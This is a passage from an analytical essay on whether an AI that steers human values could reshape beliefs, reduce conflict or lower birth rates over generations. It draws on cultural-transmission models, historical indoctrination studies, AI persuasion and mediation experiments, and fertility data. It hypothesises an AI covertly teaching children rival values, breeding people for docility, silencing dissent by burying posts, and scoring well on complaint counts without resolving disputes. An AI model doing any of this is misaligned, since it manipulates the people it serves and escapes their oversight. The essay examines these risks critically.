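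In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents choose how much effort to put into teaching their values, for example by spending time with the child or moving to a neighbourhood where other people hold the same values. They care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own standards, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy, so they want children who share their values. Their effort makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the rival value. The chance of that is 10% when 90% of people share the parents' value, and 90% when only 10% do. Parents in a small minority therefore have nine times as much to gain from the same effort, so they may try harder.

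If they do, neither value dies out. Bisin and Verdier prove that the population then moves towards the same mix of values, whatever mix it starts with. This counts against the third claim, because the effects of an AI that shaped one generation and then stopped would wear off.

But parents in a minority may also find it harder to succeed. Bisin and Verdier describe another version of the model, named after the saying that it takes a village to raise a child, in which parents' teaching works only if an outsider whom the child meets at the same time holds the same value. Parents who share their value with very few others rarely succeed, so they stop trying. The value dies out if its share of the population is below a certain threshold and spreads to everyone if it is above. If an AI pushed the old value below this threshold, that value would disappear even if the AI then stopped teaching.

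### Adding an AI to the model

In Bisin and Verdier's model, the outsider is a random member of the population. The following extension, which uses invented numbers, replaces some of those people with an AI. Suppose a share *m* of outside influence comes from an AI that always favours the rival value, and all parents are equally good at passing on their own. In each generation, a fraction 1 − *d* of children look outside the family, and the AI reaches a fraction *m* of those. The old value loses the share of them it would have won, so its share of the population changes from *q* to

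*q[1 − m(1 − d)]*.

The table shows what happens when the AI supplies 40% of outside influence (*m* = 0.4).

| Generation | Share with the old value, *d* = 0.5 | Share with the old value, *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 72% | 83% |
| 2 | 58% | 76% |
| 3 | 46% | 70% |
| 4 | 37% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 59% |

Stronger families slow the decline without stopping it. With *d* = 0.5, the old value loses half its holders in about three generations, and with *d* = 0.8 in about eight. The AI can cause this decline without persuading any adults, as long as it influences the children in every generation whose parents have not convinced them.

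The result depends heavily on the assumption that all parents teach equally well. By Bisin and Verdier's reasoning, parents with the rival value could teach less, since the AI would spread it for them. Suppose they stopped teaching altogether, while parents with the old value still succeeded half the time. If the AI had 40% of outside influence, the old value would settle at a third of the population rather than disappear. More generally, when the old value is rare, it survives in this version as long as its holders' *d* is greater than *m*.

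An AI that looked after people could also lower *d* itself. Ines's nieces might once have learned what their parents cared about during car journeys and arguments over supper. If the AI drives the car and settles the arguments, their parents have fewer chances to teach them. Minority parents may also want to send their children to a school where other families share their values, which they can't do if the AI runs every school.

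### When holders of the old value have more children

Families that hold the old value might also be larger, especially if that value includes wanting children. Suppose they have *f* times as many children as other families. When the old value is rare, its share still grows from one generation to the next if

*fd + (1 − d)(1 − m)*

is greater than 1. The first term counts the children whom these parents convince. The second counts children from other families who pick up the old value outside the home, despite the AI.

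With *m* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, *f* must exceed 1.4. If other families had two children, those with the old value would need more than 2.8 on average. With *d* = 0.8, *f* must exceed only 1.1, so more than 2.2 children would be enough. Communities that combine large families with their own schools would have both a high *f* and a high *d*.

A growing minority would not necessarily become a majority. If *d* = 0.5 and holders of the old value had twice as many children as everyone else, their share of the population would level off at about 43%, because the AI would keep winning over some of their children.

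People who hold the old value may not have larger families, either. In one version of their model, Bisin and Verdier hold parents' teaching fixed and let them choose how many children to have. Parents then have fewer children if they expect them to grow up with values the parents dislike. People with common values have larger families, and the rarer value tends to disappear. If an AI made the old value rare, the people who still held it might therefore have fewer children to pass it on to.

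### East Germany after reunification

No AI has taught several generations, but governments have tried to shape children's values, and researchers have measured some of the results. Divided Germany offers an unusually clear comparison because people with a common history lived under two different economic systems from 1945 to 1990.

*Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) compared the views of East and West Germans after reunification. East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention, even after adjusting for how much they stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. It was also shrinking, and the paper calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

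Twenty-seven years after reunification, the difference remained and was closing much more slowly than at first. Germans born in the 1990s never lived under communism, but those with at least one parent from East Germany were more likely to think that the state should provide financial security for families and the elderly. Their parents probably passed on some of this view, but many of them also grew up among teachers and neighbours who had lived under communism, so their parents' influence may not explain all of it.

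*The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists teaching the virtues of communism in schools as one possible cause of the difference between East and West Germans. East Germans had also spent decades relying on the state for jobs and housing, which is closer to how the steering AI works than a lesson in Marxism is. Part of the difference could also reflect who stayed in East Germany, since millions of people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked the system were presumably more likely to go.

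### New textbooks in China

A change in Chinese textbooks makes it easier to isolate the effect of teaching. At different times between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new politics curriculum for students entering high school. Two students from the same province who started a year apart could therefore study different books while living through the same events. The government openly said it wanted to shape students' views.

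In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students who had used the old textbooks with those who had used the new ones, allowing for differences between provinces and between years. About 94% of the students correctly identified the cover of the textbook their province had used.

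Students who studied the new books trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without constraints. These views shifted by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, which suggests the books had not simply made students more trusting overall.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which measure the share of people who adopted a view because of the new books, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all their questions was 8%, which is high compared with published estimates for television and radio. The old value in the AI model also happens to lose 8% of its holders per generation when *d* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.4. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but something about as persuasive as a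 new politics textbook could cause a decline on that scale if it worked on every generation.

The new books also failed in some of their aims. Students' sense of national identity, probably the closest thing in the survey to a lasting value, hardly changed. Their willingness to protect the environment, which the government wanted to increase, fell slightly, though this could have been chance. Students made fewer risky investments, but their political activity didn't change significantly. Trust in officials is also partly a belief about what officials are like, so a corruption scandal could reverse it without changing anyone's standards.

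The effects were about as large among students who had left school several years earlier as among recent leavers. Cantoni and colleagues had good reason to expect Peking University students to be hard to persuade, given the university's reputation for liberal views, but these students had also learned their textbooks unusually well. Only 18.6% of those invited answered the survey, though a paper follow-up reached 78% of the non-respondents it approached and gave mostly similar results. These results do not show what the students will teach their own children.

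### Nazi schooling

The Nazis made a far more intense effort to shape German children's values. Teachers brought race into every subject, and membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory. Its official training handbook devoted 45 of 105 pages to racial ideology.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in two national surveys, from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave strongly hostile answers to each of three questions about Jews. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the gap at 5.8 percentage points. The people born in the 1930s were in their late fifties to mid-seventies when surveyed, and the youngest had been only about six when the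 regime fell.

Most of the effect did not reach the next generation. The share of committed anti-Semites was less than half as high among people born in the 1940s, and lower still among those born after 1950, many of whom had parents who went to Nazi schools. After 1945 the new authorities changed what schools taught and anti-Semitism lost official support, so the outside influence described in the model now worked against it.

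But in towns where the indoctrination had been most effective, even people born after 1975 were more anti-Semitic than the town's earlier voting record would predict. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) also reports evidence that parents passed these attitudes to their children. Such attitudes can survive locally for centuries. *Hatred transformed*, also by Voigtländer and Voth, reports that towns that had pogroms around 1350, during the Black Death, were still more anti-Semitic than others in the 1920s and 1930s.

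Local history also affected how well the teaching worked. Nazi schooling had its largest effect in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, and much less effect elsewhere. This looks more like the version of Bisin and Verdier's model in which home and school reinforce each other than the version in which outnumbered parents resist. An AI that taught values contrary to those of most homes might have the most difficulty changing its first generation of pupils.

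Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect mainly to schools and youth organisations because local differences in radio ownership, cinema seats and party membership did not predict it. They reasoned by elimination, since they had no German towns without Nazi schools for comparison. The children also lived through bombing, defeat and often the loss of a father, and the surveys cannot fully separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of what they learned in class.

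### Breeding instead of teaching

An AI could also influence which people have children. *Are we the Wolves now?* describes this kind of breeding, which might divide people into specialised castes. The transmission model does not apply to genetic changes.

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation, *R = h²S*. The selection differential, *S*, is the parents' average on some trait minus the whole population's average. Heritability, *h²*, here means the proportion of variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. Their product, *R*, is the expected change in the next generation's average.

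Suppose an AI selects for calmness, which has a heritability of 0.4, and parents in each generation are on average 0.2 standard deviations calmer than the population they come from (the selection differential). Average calmness then rises by 0.08 standard deviations per generation, or 0.8 over ten generations, which takes about 250 to 300 years. The average person would then be calmer than about 79% of people at the start.

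Even a differential of 0.2 would take a lot of steering. If the AI achieved this by favouring the calmer half of the population, that half would need to have about five children for every three in the other half, in every generation. The equation assumes that heritability stays the same, though it can change as conditions change or as genetic variation runs out.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. In each generation, they let only about 5% of males and 20% of females breed, choosing those that reacted to people with the least fear and aggression. They did not train the foxes. The tamest class, which sought out human contact and licked people's hands like dogs, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth.

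This selection was much stronger than in the example. If tameness followed a bell curve, choosing so few parents would give a selection differential of roughly 1.7 standard deviations, more than eight times that in the example. Foxes can breed at about a year old, so twenty generations took the researchers a few decades, while twenty human generations would take five or six centuries. The foxes came from fur farms, where people had been breeding foxes for decades, so they may have started out tamer than wild foxes.

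Humans may already have gone through something similar without a breeder. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, people in the middle and late Paleolithic preferred less aggressive partners and companions, making the species more cooperative over many generations. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* (Raviv, Jacobson and colleagues, 2023) lists features that humans share with domesticated mammals, including childlike faces, a long childhood and more play. The pressure might have come from a wider search for food, or from a harsh climate that forced groups to share.

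The hypothesis is disputed and hard to test. No other human species survives for comparison, and the bonobo was the only other animal widely proposed as self-domesticated before Raviv and colleagues added elephants. They did so partly because genes that evolution has favoured in African elephants overlap with those linked to domestication, but they admit that much of the behavioural evidence is anecdotal or observational. Even if the hypothesis is right, the process took tens of thousands of years or more, so it is weak evidence of what an AI could do in three centuries.

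Raviv and colleagues also distinguish self-domesticated animals, which become friendlier to their own kind, from dogs, which have mainly become friendlier to humans. An AI that wanted people to get on with each other would therefore be selecting for a different trait than an AI that wanted people to obey it.

For an AI, breeding has one advantage over teaching, which is that a change in temperament would not fade just because the AI stopped selecting for it. But a temperament is not a value, and a calm person can be committed to almost anything. Selective breeding is also slow. A commenter on *Are we the Wolves now?* suggested that an AI could instead condition people psychologically, without waiting for generations to pass. The gene editing that the essay imagines would also be faster, because an AI could choose genes directly and the breeder's equation would no longer limit the rate of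 change. But few people could mistake gene editing for ordinary care.

### A teacher that neither ages nor dies

Every government that has tried to shape children's values has had to rely on people, who grow old and have to be replaced. The teachers of one generation were the pupils of the last, and some of them will have lost interest or changed their minds. Nazi schooling lasted 12 years, and East Germany lasted about 40. Most of the evidence on how long taught values last therefore comes from societies where the regime that taught them had ended.

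An AI could give Ines's nieces, their children and their grandchildren the same lesson, so in the model *m* never falls and the AI never changes sides. After ten generations, about 10% of the population would still hold the old value with *d* = 0.5, and about 39% with *d* = 0.8. The AI would also outlive everyone who remembered life without it. A grandmother in East Germany could tell her family what things had been like before the war. After a century, only records could contradict a steering AI's account of the past, and the AI might keep those records.

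But a system that never dies can still change, since developers now replace their models every few months and each new version may behave differently from the last. A system that learns from users' ratings would also tend to follow changes in taste, which would make it more like Bisin and Verdier's random outsider than a fixed teacher. If several AI systems favoured different values, their influence might largely cancel out. The steady decline in the table requires the AI to favour the same value for more than a century, through every upgrade.

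If an AI did shape children's values, its task would probably become easier over the generations. The first parents would have grown up without the AI, and many would resist what it taught their children. The third generation's parents would be its former pupils. They would want what was best for their children but judge it by the standards they had learned from the AI, so this "imperfect empathy" would help the AI. Home and school would teach the same values, as they did in the districts where Nazi teaching worked best. If support for the old value had by then fallen below a tipping point like the one in the village model, switching off the AI would not bring that value back.

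## Reducing conflict

Less conflict is one of the two outcomes people most often imagine from an AI that steers human values, and it is the easier one to welcome. But conflict can fall for very different reasons, including some that nobody would want.

### Four reasons for a quiet river

Suppose farmers upstream and a town downstream have fought for years over a river that runs low every summer. Last year there were thirty protests, and somebody set fire to a pumping station. Since a steering AI took over the water supply, there has been no trouble. There are four possible explanations.

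- The AI settled the dispute fairly. It shares out the water under rules that both sides helped to write, and it hears appeals. The farmers would still like more.
- People found that they agree. After studying the river's records, farmers and townspeople alike came to think that drinking water should come first in a drought.
- They stopped caring. The AI pays the farmers whether or not anything grows, and after a few years they lost interest in their fields.
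- They lost the means to object. The AI runs the only message service, and posts about the river now reach almost nobody.

An observer could not tell these apart by counting protests alone. Three other measurements would help, and the last would test who notices a mistake.

| | Anonymous opinions on who should get the water | Willingness to give up a day's income to change the shares | One side's share drops by mistake |
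|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fairly | Still differ | Low, since most accept the rules | That side appeals, and wins |
| Agreement | Have converged | Low, since few want a change | Both sides point it out |
| Stopped caring | Vague, with many "don't knows" | Almost none | Hardly anyone notices |
| Lost the means | Still differ sharply | High | People notice, but nothing happens in public |

The observer would have to run these checks independently of the AI. An AI scored on the number of complaints it receives could score equally well in any of the four ways, and settling conflicts fairly might take the most work.

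Agreement may require only better information, and a fair settlement can leave everyone's values unchanged. Only the farmers who stopped caring have clearly changed their standards. An AI might also produce that kind of calm over centuries by breeding people for docility.

### A machine that looks for common ground

AI has already helped small groups agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

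Typically, five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picked the winner. The members never argued with each other directly. They then criticised the winning statement in private, the machine revised it, and they voted again.

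Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the human mediators were not professionals. Agreement within groups also rose. Tessler and colleagues measured it as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, which grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read each other's opinions.

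Some of this was agreement, and some was closer to accepting a fair settlement. Participants said they had moved towards the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and had not changed their view in 60%. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. They call this "settled disagreement".

Opinions were more likely to move towards the majority than away from it, even though the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers would justify (36% against 29%). This small pull towards the majority hardly matters in an hour-long session, but it might add up if one AI mediated most disputes for decades. No experiment has tested whether it would.

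The result also depends on how the machine counts votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe an earlier version with several possible rules, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. They point out that designers could choose a rule that amplifies minorities. An unaccountable AI could choose one that weakens them, and the group would see only a well-written statement, not the rule used to produce it.

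*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation and that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. If sceptics don't take part, an AI mediator will find more agreement than exists in the population.

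### Correcting false beliefs

Some disputes last because one side believes something false about the other, for example that the town is secretly selling the farmers' water. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute their particular evidence, while others chatted with it about a neutral topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and 12.3 points more in a repeat of the experiment. The effect in the first experiment had not faded two months later. The effect was much smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

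Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, objected that most participants still believed their theory afterwards and that the needs that drew them to it remained. Costello himself said in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that other experiments would have to replicate the lasting effect.

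Later work has replicated the immediate effect and helped to explain it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, removing possible causes one at a time. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, where an unrelated chat reduced it by only 1.4. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. A single tailored message was about 79% as effective as a conversation. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

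This kind of persuasion therefore works mainly by informing people, and depends little on the warmth that might make Josef trust his carer. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports a study in which it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. The method may also reduce hostility between groups. A study published by the ADL, an American organisation that opposes antisemitism, found that short AI dialogues also reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

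An AI can also spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to persuade people of falsehoods, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false persuasion. Both remedies require someone who can instruct the AI or correct its claims.

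### Rearranging what people see

An AI can also affect hostility without talking to anyone. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of the social network X. The researchers' software moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hatred of the other party down the feed for some users and up for others.

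The average change was about two points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the opposing party, according to a Northeastern University article about the study. People felt warmer after seeing less hostility and cooler after seeing more. The reordering also affected how angry and sad they felt. The change in warmth is small, and ten days is too short to tell whether it lasts.

Jia, one of the researchers, told the university that they had removed nothing and that users could not notice the reordering. A steering AI could use the same method to demote insults, which might make it easier for people to settle their dispute, or to demote the farmers' complaints about the river, which would take away their means to object. Users would see a quieter feed in both cases, so an observer would need to know which posts had moved to tell the difference.

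### AI against expert persuaders

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first posted in June 2026. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each online participant exchanged text messages with a persuader about one of ten British policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes. Participants rated the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

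The human persuaders included ordinary people (some of whom had won a four-round persuasion tournament), world championship debaters, and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points further than the neutral chat did. The table shows how much less persuasive the experts and a deliberately slowed AI were than the unrestricted AI.

| Persuader | Experience or handicap | Shortfall, in points |
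|---|---|---|
| 56 elite debaters | Chose their issues, researched them and practised, with £1,000 bonuses on offer | 6.0 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | Also practised against the AI and saw what it would have said | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |
| AI with limits | Restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and message length | 4.2 |

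Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The experts in this study competed with the AI to persuade people, so the study doesn't show how easily an AI could change an expert's mind about their own subject.

AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters because it says more. It replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell which claims were false.

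The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects later disappeared. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Donors received another £1 about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

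### From one opinion to a lifelong value

A farmer whom the AI persuades to accept a water meter has changed his mind about meters, but probably not about what makes a deal fair. A change in his values should also affect his views on questions the AI never raised, and what he does when he has to give something up. Costello and colleagues' first study found a small effect beyond the topic discussed, as belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after a conversation about just one theory. But the follow-up on donations suggests that people who act generously after a conversation may not stay more generous.

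A steering AI would talk with the same person many times. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by 12.9 points, and 85% of the total shift fades over the next ten months. With one conversation every ten months, the shift remaining just before each new one would be only about 2 points. With monthly conversations and a steady rate of fading, it would settle at about 60 points. That is more than half the scale, and the calculation must fail long before then, presumably because an argument moves people less when they have heard it many times. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and results from single conversations cannot show how much a lifetime of them would shift opinions.

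Competition between AIs could also limit the effect. If the farmers and the town each had an AI that could move a listener by about 14 points, someone who talked to both might end up with roughly the same view as before, though perhaps better informed. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' 2026 study worked in much the same way.

Opposing AI persuaders cancel each other out only if people hear both sides and the two AIs are about equally capable. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even then, the companies that build the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Rival AIs might also share an assumption that goes unchallenged. The farmers' AI and the town's AI could disagree completely about water while both treating anger as a symptom to soothe. After thirty years of this, people might have come to think of anger as an illness without changing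 their views on water.

### What would a calmer society lose?

The best argument for a calmer society is that fewer people would be killed. A woman killed in a feud doesn't benefit from any reform it later leads to. Fear of violence also affects many people who never experience it, such as parents who keep their children indoors and families who move away. And people learn nothing about justice from most quarrels. If an AI talks two drunk men out of a fight outside a pub, it destroys nothing of value.

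A society can learn from other quarrels that something is wrong, because people who suffer under a rule often find its faults before the people who wrote it do. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper describes how the United States allocated donated kidneys in the early 2000s. The system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant might give them. This seemed reasonable, but people objected that it might discriminate against the elderly, ignore medical urgency and treat some demographic groups unfairly. After a 20-year process that included public consultations, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

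An AI mediator might have shortened those 20 years considerably. But an AI that kept patients content with their place on the list would have left the old formula unchanged, and the formula's designers would have had no reason to think it unfair. This danger exists even if the AI means well, because it also depends on people's complaints to discover when it is wrong about what they need.

### Birmingham, 1963

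Nobody arrested the kidney patients for objecting, but police jailed many of the Black protesters who marched against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963, including Martin Luther King. Police also turned dogs and fire hoses on marching schoolchildren. In May, business leaders agreed to begin desegregating. In September, members of the Ku Klux Klan bombed a church and killed four girls.

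Eight white clergymen had called the demonstrations unwise and untimely, and urged people to rely on negotiation and the courts. King replied from jail that white moderates preferred the absence of tension to the presence of justice. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of him, but by 2011, 94% had a favourable one.

A steering AI could have kept Birmingham quiet in any of the four ways. If it had ended segregation before anyone needed to march, those girls might have lived, and the only remaining objection would be that it had the power to decide the matter. But a mediator that looked for the most widely acceptable statement could have produced something worse. About two in five residents were Black, so a typical group of five would have had three white and two Black members. The statement they could most easily endorse might have called for gradual change,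 which is close to what the clergymen wanted. A statement can represent everyone's opinion fairly and still be unjust if one of those opinions is that some people should have fewer rights.

The AI could also have made Black residents comfortable enough to stop minding segregation, or hidden their protests from everyone else. Either way, there would have been no marches, no fire hoses and probably no bomb, and the crime figures would have looked the same as if the AI had ended segregation.

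Birmingham is easy to judge because we know how it turned out. Dissenters are often wrong. The white crowds who tried to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school in 1957 were also protesting, and giving in to them would have been a disaster. But people at the time disagreed about which protesters were right, and a society that silences both groups cannot find out. It can listen to both without tolerating violence. An AI that wanted fewer deaths in Birmingham could have made dissent safer, without reducing it, by protecting the marchers from the police and the Klan.

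The change in opinion about King also depended on later generations being free to disagree with their parents. If an AI had taught those generations to value calm above everything else, they might have remembered the marches as a regrettable disturbance and agreed with the clergymen.

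## Lowering birth rates

The other outcome people often imagine under a steering AI is a long fall in births until few or no people are left. Births have already been falling for decades, and for most of that time AI played no part in the decline.

### The decline so far

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. That may be too high. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) adjusted the UN's figures to reflect recent birth records. Their estimate for 2026, as summarised in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, is no more than 2.19. They put the world's replacement rate at about 2.20, slightly above the usual 2.1, partly because more children die young in poorer countries. They accept that the difference between 2.19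 and 2.20 could be measurement error.

The 2026 figures below are UN estimates listed in *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG that covers the world's 20 largest economies. The 2025 figures are more recent national ones.

| Country | Children per woman | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.27 | 2026 |
| Indonesia | 2.08 | 2026 |
| India | 1.93 | 2026 |
| United States | about 1.6 | 2026 |
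| Mexico | 1.51 | 2025 |
| Iran | 1.35 | 2025 |
| Colombia | 1.01 | 2025 |
| China | about 1.0 | 2026 |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 2025 |
| South Korea | about 0.8 | 2025 |

Of the 20 largest economies, only Saudi Arabia has a fertility rate above 2.1 births per woman, and half are below 1.5. The estimate for China's rate is probably too high. The UN expected 6.2 births per 1,000 people there in 2025, but Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) gives the actual figure as 5.6, the lowest on record.

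The world's average fertility rate was almost 5 children per woman in 1950, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). Many developed countries had fallen below the replacement level by the early 1970s, half a century before ChatGPT was released.

Nobody has fully explained why birth rates are falling. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations, such as housing costs and smartphones, fits a decline that is now steepest in low- and middle-income countries. They accept changing preferences and social norms as the explanation "more by elimination than by conviction", and conjecture that modern life in general makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) adds that, at a given level of income, countries were more likely to begin the decline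 if culturally similar or neighbouring countries already had. People may learn from each other what a normal family looks like, and an AI that talked to everyone could also influence their idea of one. Its effect would be hard to detect because birth rates were already falling.

### How quickly a population shrinks

At 1.4 children per woman and a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. The table shows how this decline compounds over generations, and compares it with a milder decline and a rate like South Korea's.

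| Children per woman | After 3 generations | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 63% | 46% | 21% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.006% |

Birth rates can fall without early deaths or prohibitions. Small changes in people's lives can greatly change the average number of children per woman. If half of all women had one fewer child, an average of 1.8 would fall to 1.3. A woman may share her mother's values but have one child instead of two because her flat is smaller, so a low birth rate is not in itself evidence of value shaping.

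The decline would still be slow. If the whole world had 1.4 children per woman, about 140 million people, more than live in Japan, would be left after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. The population would take about a thousand years to fall to 10,000, or a little over 400 years at South Korea's birth rate. For humanity to fade away in a century, as in the Mother Jones story, people would have to stop having children almost completely.

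World population is still growing, because the large generations of past decades are now having children and older people are living longer. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

If birth rates later recovered, the population would stop shrinking but would not return to its old size. If women averaged 1.4 children for three generations and then 2.1 again, the population would settle at about 30% of its old size. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the world population, whose eventual size depends on when fertility starts to rise again. According to the paper's calculations, if fertility never rises again, four-fifths of all the births there will ever be have already happened.

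### Small families on television

Researchers have used television to test whether people copy the families they see on screen. Brazil's biggest network, Rede Globo, reached different parts of the country at different times, and its soap operas mostly showed small families. Between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and another 21% had one.

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared women's births before and after the Brazilian TV network Globo reached their area. Access to Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women old enough to have had several children already, which suggests that they stopped having children sooner. Parents who could watch Globo were also much more likely to name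 their babies after characters in that year's soaps, so they were evidently paying attention. But the effect accounts for only a small part of the decline in Brazilian fertility, which fell by more than half between 1960 and 1991.

Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) came closer to measuring values. They interviewed women in 180 Indian villages over three years, during which 21 of the villages got cable television. Women in those 21 villages became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also had fewer births during the study, mainly because they waited longer between children. They may still have as many children in the end, so three years is too short to show that families became smaller. Iversen and Palmer-Jones later reanalysed the data and disputed parts of the interpretation, which Jensen and Oster defended.

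The third well-known case is MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, an American show that began in 2009 and followed teenagers through pregnancy and the exhausting months afterwards. Kearney and Levine (2015) compared areas where MTV had been more and less popular before the show began, and concluded that it reduced teenage births by 4.3%. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner then showed that the effect disappeared once they allowed for different trends in areas with different ethnic make-up or unemployment. They also found an apparent effect years before the show aired. Kearney and Levine stood by their result, but the early effect is hard to explain if the show was the cause.

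The Brazilian and Indian studies are therefore the better evidence that media can lower births, though the Brazilian effect is small. A soap opera shows every viewer the same family, whereas an AI companion could discuss a user's own life with her every evening. That might lower births more, but nobody has measured an AI companion's effect on family size.

### Payments and force

Governments have mostly paid people to have more children, not fewer, but the results are still relevant because they show how far payments can influence the decision.

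From 1988 to 1997, Quebec paid parents for each new baby, with up to C$8,000 for a third or later child. In *Subsidizing the Stork*, Milligan (2005) compared how births changed among families in Quebec and similar families elsewhere in Canada when the payments began and when they ended. He estimated that births rose by about 12% on average, and by about 25% among families who qualified for the largest payment. Some parents may only have had a planned baby earlier, in which case the number of children people had over their lifetimes would have risen by less.

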